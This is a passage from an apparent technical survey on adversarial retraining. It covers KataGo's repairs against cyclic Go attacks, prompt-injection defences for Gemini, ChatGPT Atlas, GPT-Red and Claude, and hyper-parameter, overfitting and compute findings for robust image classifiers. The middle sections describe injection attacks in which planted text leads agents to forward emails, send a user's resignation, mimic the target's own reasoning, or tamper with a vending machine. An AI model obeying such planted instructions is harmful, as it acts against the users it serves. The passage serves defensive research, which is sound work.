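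The gift attack came from an adversary that started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary then revives a group that had seemed dead. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. More search largely prevents the mistake, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

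In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack. By May, neither adversary won more than a few games in a hundred. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new cyclic adversary, which made KataGo form a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

Repeated repairs did not clearly make new attacks harder to find. Wang and colleagues had suggested that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacking KataGo take too much compute. But the successive cyclic adversaries took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 days of fine-tuning on a single standard graphics processor. The last one used 0.7% of the compute used to train the version it beat. Tseng and colleagues attribute this quick success partly to a simpler training schedule and partly to luck. The new attack was also easier for people to copy. A Go expert on the team used it to beat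 the December 2023 version on his third attempt, without computer help. With the previous cyclic attack, he had needed more than 20 attempts against a version using less search.

### Whether the repair made KataGo weaker

The gift attack appeared after the cyclic repair, so the repair might have caused the weakness, but Wu thought it more likely that the adversary was specialised than that the weakness was new. The gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 version, even at four visits, which looks like evidence that the repair did harm. But it had trained against the December 2023 version, which has a different network design, and may have been bad at steering the older version into the positions it exploits. When Wu examined older networks, he found that they also evaluated the positions from the gift adversary's games incorrectly.

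This suggests that the weakness existed before the repair, although Tseng and colleagues do not say whether the networks he examined predate December 2022. Training a new gift adversary against a version from before that date would test this directly. Until someone does so, the case does not show negative transfer.

The last cyclic adversary's 56% win rate against the May 2024 version of KataGo is not evidence of negative transfer either. Its predecessor had won 27% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits. The new adversary won 35% against that same version, so it was a stronger attacker in general. One would expect its win rate to be higher against the May version, which it was trained on.

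KataGo's ordinary play did not visibly weaken. The December 2023 version was the strongest at the time, and the May 2024 version was slightly stronger. But both had a better network design and much more training than the 2022 version, which could hide a small loss of strength from adversarial retraining.

Ordinary training can also affect robustness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built around a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, without giving it any adversarial positions. As its ordinary play improved, it became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary. A change in robustness between two versions of KataGo might therefore have nothing to do with the repair. The clearest evidence that the repair had an effect is that each adversary's win rate fell after Wu added positions from its games.

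### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also retrained KataGo themselves, starting from the June 2022 version. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of the games they used to retrain KataGo, a far larger share than KataGo's developers used, and the rest were self-play. They were willing to give up some strength in ordinary play for robustness.

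The final victim still beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from a window of recent games large enough to include every previous round. They had not planned for the window to cover every round, and they did not test the explanation by repeating the experiment with a smaller one. The attacks were also all cyclic, so learning to resist a new one may have interfered little with resistance to the old ones.

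New adversaries still beat the final victim. The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Another, trained with less than 5% of the victim's training compute and without access to the victims from earlier rounds, won 81% at 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original cyclic adversary against the unrepaired program. The nine rounds therefore protected the victim when it could search deeply, but not enough to make it safe.

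The ninth adversary also beat every earlier victim, so retraining probably did not create the weakness it exploited. Ziegler and colleagues found much the same with their story classifier. Retraining also gave the victims some protection against an adversary they had not trained against. This cyclic adversary, trained against KataGo's December 2023 version, won only 5% of games against the final victim. Resistance to it improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off.

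The victims did not generalise from one of these cyclic attacks to another, and a slightly different group of stones inside the ring was often enough to defeat them again. To a person, the attacks are all nearly the same, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the others.

The final victim was weaker in ordinary play than the program it started from. At 4,096 visits, it rated 107 Elo points lower and lost 66% of the games between them, though it was still far stronger than any human. The cause of the drop in strength is uncertain because the retraining also left out several features of KataGo's normal self-play and used only one set of rules. Retraining a copy on the same simplified self-play, without the adversary, would have shown how much of the drop came from resisting attacks.

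### Gemini and hidden instructions

Assistants that read emails and web pages are exposed to prompt injection, in which text written by an attacker gets the assistant to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The user is usually the victim, not the attacker as in most jailbreaks. For example, when a user asks for a summary of new emails, one of them may contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger.

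Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks:

1. They wrote varied conversations in which the assistant uses tools such as email and handles invented private information.
2. They ran automated attacks to find injected text that made the assistant leak the information, and used the results to generate thousands more.
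3. They produced a safe response to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the warning's help at test time, and also used reinforcement learning.

The safe responses stayed close to what the model would normally write, to reduce the risk of making its ordinary answers worse. The training included attacks that misuse the email tool but none that misuse the calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5, with new attacks built against each model.

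| Attack method | Email tool | Calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

Gemini 2.5 almost completely resisted Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking text, but remained much more vulnerable to the other two methods, which write ordinary sentences. TAP, one of those two, worked almost as well against the calendar as it had before. All three methods had helped produce the training data, so even this test included no unfamiliar attack method.

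Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with stored attacks. Across 1,799 prompts, attacks built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts used tools absent from the adversarial training. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. It is more capable, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. They suspect that this limited the improvement against TAP and Actor Critic. If so, the training may have helped more than the table shows.

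A warning in the prompt was more effective than retraining in the hardest test. The warning, placed after any untrusted text, told the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, compared with 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 without it. But the warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to.

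### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repair to the Atlas browser's agent, which can read pages and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise it before submitting it. In one successful attack, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

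OpenAI retrained the agent on the attacks it had found, prioritizing those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also strengthened other safeguards. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected an injection and alerted the user, but a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. OpenAI's account includes no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining helped.

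OpenAI published more about its next automated attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that models can quickly overfit to a limited set of attacks and remain vulnerable to adaptive ones. They trained GPT-Red against many defender models that were learning at the same time, so that it would look for each model's particular weaknesses. The defenders earned rewards for completing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack, which discouraged them from simply refusing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model from mid-2026.

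An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the newer model. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself.

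Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These indirect attacks matter more for an agent that works with a user's files and accounts. In one test on a real system, GPT-Red took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

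The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training attacks. KataGo also became almost unbeatable for its original adversary, but then lost to fine-tuned adversaries. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished model. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers as its models improve.

### How Anthropic's tests went out of date

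Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it trains its Claude models on prompt injections in simulated web pages and rewards them for refusing to comply. It tested them in a browser against an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts per scenario. Without other safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded, compared with 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5. Improved safeguards, including classifiers that scan web content for attacks, reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%.

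The number of attempts greatly affects an attacker's chance of success. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. A low failure rate per attempt may therefore give little protection against someone who can keep trying.

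Anthropic has since trained its models against a library of attacks found by automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When an attack succeeds against a current model, the company adds it to the library for future training. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the earlier browser test succeeded against Opus 5, even without other safeguards. The company therefore replaced that test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional testers.

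On the harder test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, again without other safeguards. The best safeguards from November 2025 lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%. In the earlier test, safeguards from the same period had prevented most successful attacks. The two tests used different settings and grading, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, defences that work well against familiar attacks can evidently do little against new ones.

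Opus 5 improved on the harder test as well as the old one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Gray Swan's general test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. As with Gemini, these comparisons are between different models, and adversarial training is only one of the changes. Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 in the harder test when the model's newer safeguards were switched on.

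### What happened to ordinary ability

Google and OpenAI both say their training did not harm ordinary performance, but they give little evidence. Shi and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392, which matched other leading models, on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. The finished model was therefore competitive, but it might have scored higher without the adversarial training. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for general capabilities and over-refusal and found no loss, but it gives no figures in its announcement. Anthropic does not discuss the effect on ordinary performance in either of its accounts.

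The best evidence comes from an experimental version of a commercial model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini before and after adversarial retraining. They trained it to prioritize the company's instructions, then the app developer's, then the user's, and finally any text from outside tools. For example, if the developer tells the model to keep a PIN secret, it should do so even when a user demands the number.

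A second language model wrote the conflicting instructions, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, where a refusal counted as a failure, and a small number of ordinary tasks. All figures below are percentages except the preference score.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to human attackers who adapt | 63.8 | 88.2 |
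| Average over 16 robustness tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Harmless requests like those in training | 79 | 100 |
| Harmless requests from another collection | 91 | 90 |
| Advanced science questions | 83 | 83 |
| Competition mathematics | 93 | 94 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of an older model, o1 | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gain against human attackers is especially useful evidence because those attackers could adapt to the retrained model. Guo and colleagues also ran 12 tests with tasks unlike those in training. The model's robustness did not fall in any of them, so there was no sign of negative transfer between the kinds of attack they tested.

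They describe the losses in chat quality as slight, but a five-point fall may still matter to a company, since the questions resembled those people ask ChatGPT. The science and mathematics tests did not show the loss, much as standard knowledge tests had not shown side effects in research models. Over-refusal does not obviously explain the loss, because the model answered almost as many harmless requests as before in one collection and more in the other. The before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the attacks caused the loss or whether any further reinforcement learning would have had a similar effect.

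## Hyper-parameter studies: how far the losses depend on training settings

Most of the losses described so far come from training with one choice of settings, and another choice might have avoided some of them. These settings, called hyper-parameters, include the length of training and the size of each weight update. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) changed one routine setting and raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack by almost six points, with hardly any change in clean accuracy. Anyone comparing two networks that differ in such a setting could mistake its effect for that of the training attack.

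### The settings that adversarial retraining adds

Adversarial retraining adds at least five settings to those of ordinary training. The table shows how each tends to affect accuracy when the test attack stays the same.

| Change in training | Clean accuracy | Robustness to the training attack | Robustness to other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger attack budget | Falls | Rises, then falls | Often rises, then falls |
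| More attack steps per image | Falls | Rises, most clearly under strong test attacks | Little evidence |
| Larger share of attacked examples | Falls | Rises, then sometimes falls | Little evidence |
| Earlier start of full-strength attacks | Little change | Little change | Little evidence |
| Heavier protective term | Usually falls slightly | Often rises, but too much weight can destroy it | Can rise, depending on the attack |

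The evidence on other attacks is thin because most sweeps test only the attack type used in training. The evidence on the budget comes from Kang and colleagues' tests on unseen attacks and Kireev and colleagues' tests on corrupted images, where small budgets helped more than large ones.

Pang and colleagues tested fewer attack steps by stopping the PGD search early on training images. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to between 85.7% and 86.6%. Accuracy fell by less than a point under ten-step PGD but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so the weaker PGD test alone would have understated the loss. Step size matters most in single-step attacks, where a slightly larger step can make training collapse.

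Raising the budget gradually from zero over the first 10 to 20 passes through the data changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

TRADES, a widely used training method, includes a loss term that keeps predictions on attacked images close to those on clean ones. When Pang and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES and with plain PGD at matching settings, the TRADES version was 1.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack and 2.0 points less accurate on clean images. The weight given to such a term can matter a lot, as it did for Dai and colleagues' logit penalty.

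### Tuning the budget and the share of attacked examples

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) trained one network on handwritten digits and another on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. They combined five ℓ∞ budgets with ten proportions of attacked examples in each batch, from 10% to 100%, and averaged ten runs for each of the 50 combinations. They always tested with PGD, using a budget of 0.3 for digits and 0.03 for house numbers.

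Robustness tended to rise with both settings at first and then fell sharply when both were high. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the fall to networks too small to fit such strong attacks. The best settings for digits differed from those for house numbers, and the house-number results had several separate peaks. Duesterwald and colleagues conclude that no single setting works everywhere.

They then searched for the most robust network whose clean accuracy stayed within a chosen distance, β, of an ordinary network's:

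$$\text{Acc}_{\text{retrained}} > \text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}} - \beta$$

The table shows the best networks that a grid search found in 50 trials, with and without this limit. Accuracies are percentages.

| Images and limit | Attacked share | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no limit | 86% | 0.49 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| Digits, β = 1.6 points | 49% | 0.22 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
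| House numbers, no limit | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9 | 40.0 |
| House numbers, β = 14 points | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6 | 38.3 |

On house numbers, giving up 1.7 points of robustness saved 14.7 points of clean accuracy. Choosing training settings for robustness alone put clean accuracy 28 points below the ordinary network's 99.3%. About half of that loss came from the selection rule, though someone who tuned only for robustness might have concluded that robustness required all of it.

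### Separate settings for the adversarial phase

Anyone who retrains a finished model has to decide whether to reuse its original settings. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) studied this in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* by training networks first on ordinary images and then on attacked ones. They tested 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using about 50,000 GPU hours. The two phases could use different learning rates (the size of each weight update), batch sizes and momentum (how far past updates carry over into the next one).

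Allowing different settings reduced the error rate of the best configuration by an average of 9% on clean images and 5% on attacked ones. These are relative reductions, so a 5% reduction lowers a 50% error rate to 47.5%. The largest reduction was about 30%, on SVHN with the larger budget and 30% of training devoted to attacks.

The paper's headline reductions, up to 80% for clean error and 43% for error under attack, are much larger than the averages because they include ordinary phases with poor settings. They show how badly an owner can do by carrying poor settings over into retraining. The averages are a better guide to what a careful owner would gain. In the cases with the largest improvements, the better networks used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues point out that a pretrained model should need only small changes to its weights.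 Large updates could do unnecessary damage.

They also used weak attacks to find promising settings before training with 20-step PGD. On ImageNet, error rates after training with one-step or five-step attacks correlated above 95% with those after 20-step training. On the other two datasets, the correlation stayed above 80% for five steps but fell as low as 53% for one step. Adding these weak-attack trials to an existing search method let it find equally good settings up to 2.1 times as fast.

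The sweep shows that reusing settings can cause avoidable losses in clean accuracy and in robustness to the training attack. Because it did not include a second attack type, it does not show how much of the forgetting of earlier attacks is also due to reused settings.

### Routine settings with large effects

Pang and colleagues gained almost six points by changing the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255 and tried the three weight-decay values most common in earlier papers.

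| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points, so tuning weight decay on ordinary images would have given an owner no reason to prefer the most robust value. With less weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to lose robustness earlier.

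A difference in weight decay is enough to reverse a comparison between methods. At a weight decay of 0.0005, plain PGD training scored 52.19% under AutoAttack. TRADES scored 50.94% at 0.0002, the value in its original code, and 53.83% at 0.0005. TRADES therefore looks worse than PGD when each method uses its customary weight decay, but better when both use 0.0005. Among 21 earlier methods that Pang and colleagues listed, weight decay varied fivefold, batch size ranged from 32 to 256, and training length ranged from 30 to 300 passes through the training data.

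Other routine choices had effects of similar size. Switching from the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) to Adam lowered a smaller network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. Quadrupling the batch size lowered the large network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, but raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the drop.

Routine training settings can also improve robustness to one attack while reducing it to another. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied two kinds of attack that don't require access to the model's weights. Transfer attacks are built on a surrogate model, while query attacks repeatedly submit images to the target model and use its outputs to improve them. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to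 query attacks by up to 28%.

Their explanation is that a higher learning rate produces a smoother model, whose loss changes more evenly as the image changes. For query attacks, they use an existing lower bound on the size of a successful change δ:

$$\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here c is how much the loss must rise before the model makes a mistake, g is the gradient of the loss and σ measures its curvature. If c is 1 and the gradient has length 10, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.08 when the curvature is 10, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.02 when the curvature is 40. But surrogates also tend to be smooth, so attacks built on them transfer better to a smooth target.

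Zimmer and Karame then searched for settings that did well against both attacks and found good compromises, especially when several machines shared the training. If a model becomes weaker against query attacks after retraining, the cause may therefore be that its owner lowered the learning rate, regardless of which attack the retraining used.

### Robust overfitting

Training on attacked images for too long can reduce robustness to the attack used in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter call this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Ordinary networks seldom have this problem, so people often train them for as long as they can.

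Rice and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD attacks for 200 passes, cutting the learning rate tenfold after pass 100 and again after pass 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6%. The next table shows their error rates converted to accuracy, in per cent.

| Images and training attack | Robust accuracy: best → end | Clean accuracy: best → end |
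|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.8 → 48.6 | 86.1 → 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6 → 68.9 | 88.7 → 89.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 61.0 → 54.4 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.1 → 21.4 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.3 → 14.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 37.0 → 5.2 | 59.9 → 36.8 |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly as robustness fell, so monitoring clean accuracy would not have revealed the loss. The ImageNet experiments most closely resemble repairing an existing network, because Rice and colleagues continued training robust networks that other researchers had released. The ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy started at 33.6%, rose to 37.3% and then fell to less than half of that. The final ImageNet figures vary widely from pass to pass, but the decline is far larger than the variation.

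The simplest remedy is early stopping. The owner sets aside some images, attacks them regularly during training and keeps the version of the network that does best. With 1,000 such images, Rice and colleagues obtained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the best version's 53.3%. Masking parts of the training images, blending pairs of images and penalising large weights all did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy to 59.8% at best, but the gain was reliable only with early stopping.

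Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. With it, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. TRADES had looked like a large improvement partly because its code stopped training early. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

An owner who needs to preserve robustness to an earlier attack should also run that attack on the set-aside images, because the best time to stop retraining against the new attack may be too late to preserve that robustness.

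Averaging the weights over recent updates can further improve robustness. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), it raised PGD training's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%. For both networks, the best checkpoint had already been selected using held-out images.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that networks lose robustness as they forget features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. The measured use of shared features declines as robust overfitting sets in, which fits this explanation, but the forgetting could also be a symptom of some other change in the network.

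### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step attacks make training much faster, but they can cause a more sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the one-step attack used in training, but its accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses. This can happen even when the two attacks have the same type and budget and differ only in how thoroughly they search.

Pan (2026) recorded such a collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. A CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step ℓ∞ attacks fell from 45% to 0.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD within one pass through the data. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. The table compares two consecutive saves.

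| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means that two attacks push the image in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. After the collapse, the one-step attack no longer finds harmful changes, so the network is in effect training on ordinary images, which probably explains why clean accuracy rises. A three-step PGD test would also have misled the owner, because gradient masking produced by the training raised accuracy under that test to 86%.

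The two kinds of overfitting need different checks. According to Rice and colleagues, a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, in which the network still resists attacks on those images. They also found that a small increase in step size can trigger catastrophic overfitting. In long one-step training runs, a step of 10/255 eventually caused it, while a step of 7/255 led only to robust overfitting.

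To find out why training does not correct itself, Pan compared the network's current weights, w, with a running average, w̄, that moves 0.05% of the way towards w after each update. The average stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then measured networks on the line between the two:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w})$$

The line runs from the averaged network at α = 0 to the collapsed one at α = 1. Along it, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% to 77%. The gradient of the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back.

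The proposed fix resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that has two protective terms. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Average AutoAttack accuracy with the reset was 50.45%.

The evidence for the reset is weaker than those totals suggest, because only one of the four protected runs triggered it. That run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of eight points but at 7.94% with a threshold of ten, which triggered the reset one pass too late. The reset also fails with plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. The protective terms also need retuning, since the weight that Pan used for one of them on CIFAR-10 reduced AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 11.2%, while a lower weight gave 27.15%.

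Other fixes change the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026) groups them into random starting points, added penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) instead adapts the norm that shapes the one-step attack. Its method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when combined with a noisy start and a consistency term.

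The most useful comparison of these cures is the benchmark by Pan and Yao, who trained more than twenty methods with the same network, schedule and data. The best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to PGD training with weight averaging. Some cures were unreliable. ELLE, a penalty method, averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so a single run could have looked like either a success or a complete failure.

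### A newer claim of stable settings

Some newer methods come with evidence that their settings hardly need tuning. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, make small changes to an image that raise the network's confidence in the right answer, then train it to give similar answers under attack. Their method, HICAT, also estimates whether the background of each picture is helpful or misleading and discounts it accordingly. The training loss is

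$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{match}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{background}}$$

where the second term matches the answers and the third separates the object from its background. Robustness rose as either weight increased to 1 and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues also varied the budget for the confidence-raising changes from 2/255 to 16/255. At the largest value, HICAT stayed above 52% under AutoAttack, while an earlier method, UIAT, fell to about 40.5%.

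This is good evidence that HICAT tolerates changes in the settings it adds on CIFAR-10. It doesn't show that the results are stable more broadly, because Luo and colleagues kept weight decay, learning rate and training length fixed, and their main robustness tests used ℓ∞ attacks, the type used in training. HICAT's lead over its best rival on CIFAR-10 was 1.5 points. Changing the program that separates objects from backgrounds moved HICAT's score by the same amount, and the effect of weight decay in Pang and colleagues' sweep was about four times as large.

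Luo and colleagues also report that the same default settings worked on four image datasets, and HICAT came first on all of them. But for each of the four methods compared, AutoAttack accuracy is higher than on CIFAR-10 by exactly 19.67 points on SVHN and exactly 40.60 points on handwritten digits. Separately trained networks would almost never produce such constant differences, so the SVHN and digit results need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

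### Telling a tuning fault from a real conflict

Even a very large loss at one setting may be due to poor tuning. Catastrophic overfitting can remove more than 40 points of accuracy under PGD, yet other one-step methods avoid it at the same budget. Many of the losses in the retraining experiments could also be due to tuning. For instance, Croce and Hein's networks lost up to 35 points in three passes, and a lower learning rate or a different stopping point might have prevented part of that loss. Tuning is a less likely explanation for Gleave and colleagues' result, because they repeated their search over settings for the retrained runner and it still became worse at ordinary play.

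A fair sweep would look for the best accuracy under the old attack that is available at each level of accuracy under the new one. Suppose a network scores 60% under an old attack and 10% under a new one, and a first attempt at retraining changes these scores to 35% and 55%. A search over budgets, learning rates and stopping points then finds a network that scores 50% and 55%, but nothing better. Of the 25 points lost at first, 15 were due to poor settings and 10 survived the search. (These figures are invented.)

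Researchers should tune the original network as much as the retrained one. If the original had poor settings, better settings in the retraining could hide a real loss. The best result from a large search is also partly due to luck, so researchers should train that network again with new random seeds and test it on images that weren't used to select it.

A hyper-parameter search covers only the settings that researchers include in it. Duesterwald and colleagues' most robust house-number network had 40.0% accuracy under attack and 70.9% on clean images. Rice and colleagues' network, with a different design and training schedule, reached 61.0% and 89.8% at almost the same attack budget. The apparent trade-off in Duesterwald and colleagues' study was therefore far from the best available, although their search had covered the full range of possible shares of attacked training images.

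A loss that remains after a search over network design, weight decay, learning rate, stopping point and the mix of attacks is much stronger evidence of a real conflict. Zimmer and Karame's search covered two kinds of attack, but it tuned ordinary settings and did not test how retraining on one attack affects robustness against the other. The closest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. Their ℓ2 accuracy was similarly reduced whether they learned to resist shape distortions later, with replay, or trained on both attacks from the start. This suggests a real conflict, but neither training method was tested across a broad range of settings.

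## Compute measurements: what adversarial retraining costs to run

A search over training settings requires many training runs, and with adversarial training each run takes several times as much compute. Most of the extra compute goes into building the attacks, so you can estimate it by counting how many times the network runs.

### Counting passes through the network

In ordinary training, each update takes a forward pass, which computes the network's answers, and a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on the weights. Each step of a PGD attack also takes a forward and a backward pass, this time to find how the loss depends on the image. A K-step attack therefore adds about K pairs of passes to the pair that updates the weights:

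$$\text{cost multiplier} \approx K+1$$

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use an estimate under which one-step attacks double the compute needed for training, ten-step attacks multiply it by 11 and thirty-step attacks multiply it by 31. One team that used thirty-step attacks on ImageNet needed 128 GPUs.

If the trainer attacks only a share p of the images, the compute multiplier falls to pK + 1, according to the formula in *Fast AdvProp* (2022). With ten-step attacks on half the images, training takes six times as much compute as ordinary training. Mixing in ordinary images, a common way to protect clean accuracy, therefore also reduces compute.

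Training against several attacks takes more compute. If the trainer runs m attacks on every image and keeps the worst, the multiplier is mK + 1, so three ten-step attacks make it 31. Compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks because the single weight update is a small part of the total. Choosing one attack at random for each batch keeps the multiplier at 11, however many attacks are on the list. In Croce and Hein's timings, keeping the worst attack took 2.9 times as long as running one attack per batch, close to the 31/11, or 2.8, that the formula gives.

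Adversarial training with a K-step attack often takes less than K + 1 times the compute of ordinary training. An ordinary backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, partly because it computes a gradient for every weight. An attack doesn't need those gradients, so its backward pass can take about half as much compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in forward passes, with 3 for an ordinary update and 20 for a ten-step attack. TRADES, the training method used in the paper, needs one more pass to prepare the attack and 6 for the update, since it uses both the clean and the attacked image. That makes 27 in total, or nine times as much as an ordinary update. By the same accounting, plain PGD training takes 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times as much.

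Measured times vary around these two counts. The next table includes timings from Shafahi and colleagues, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) and *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020). The last column shows the time for adversarial training divided by the time for ordinary training. For Wong and colleagues, the divisor is instead the time for a method that uses one pair of passes per update.

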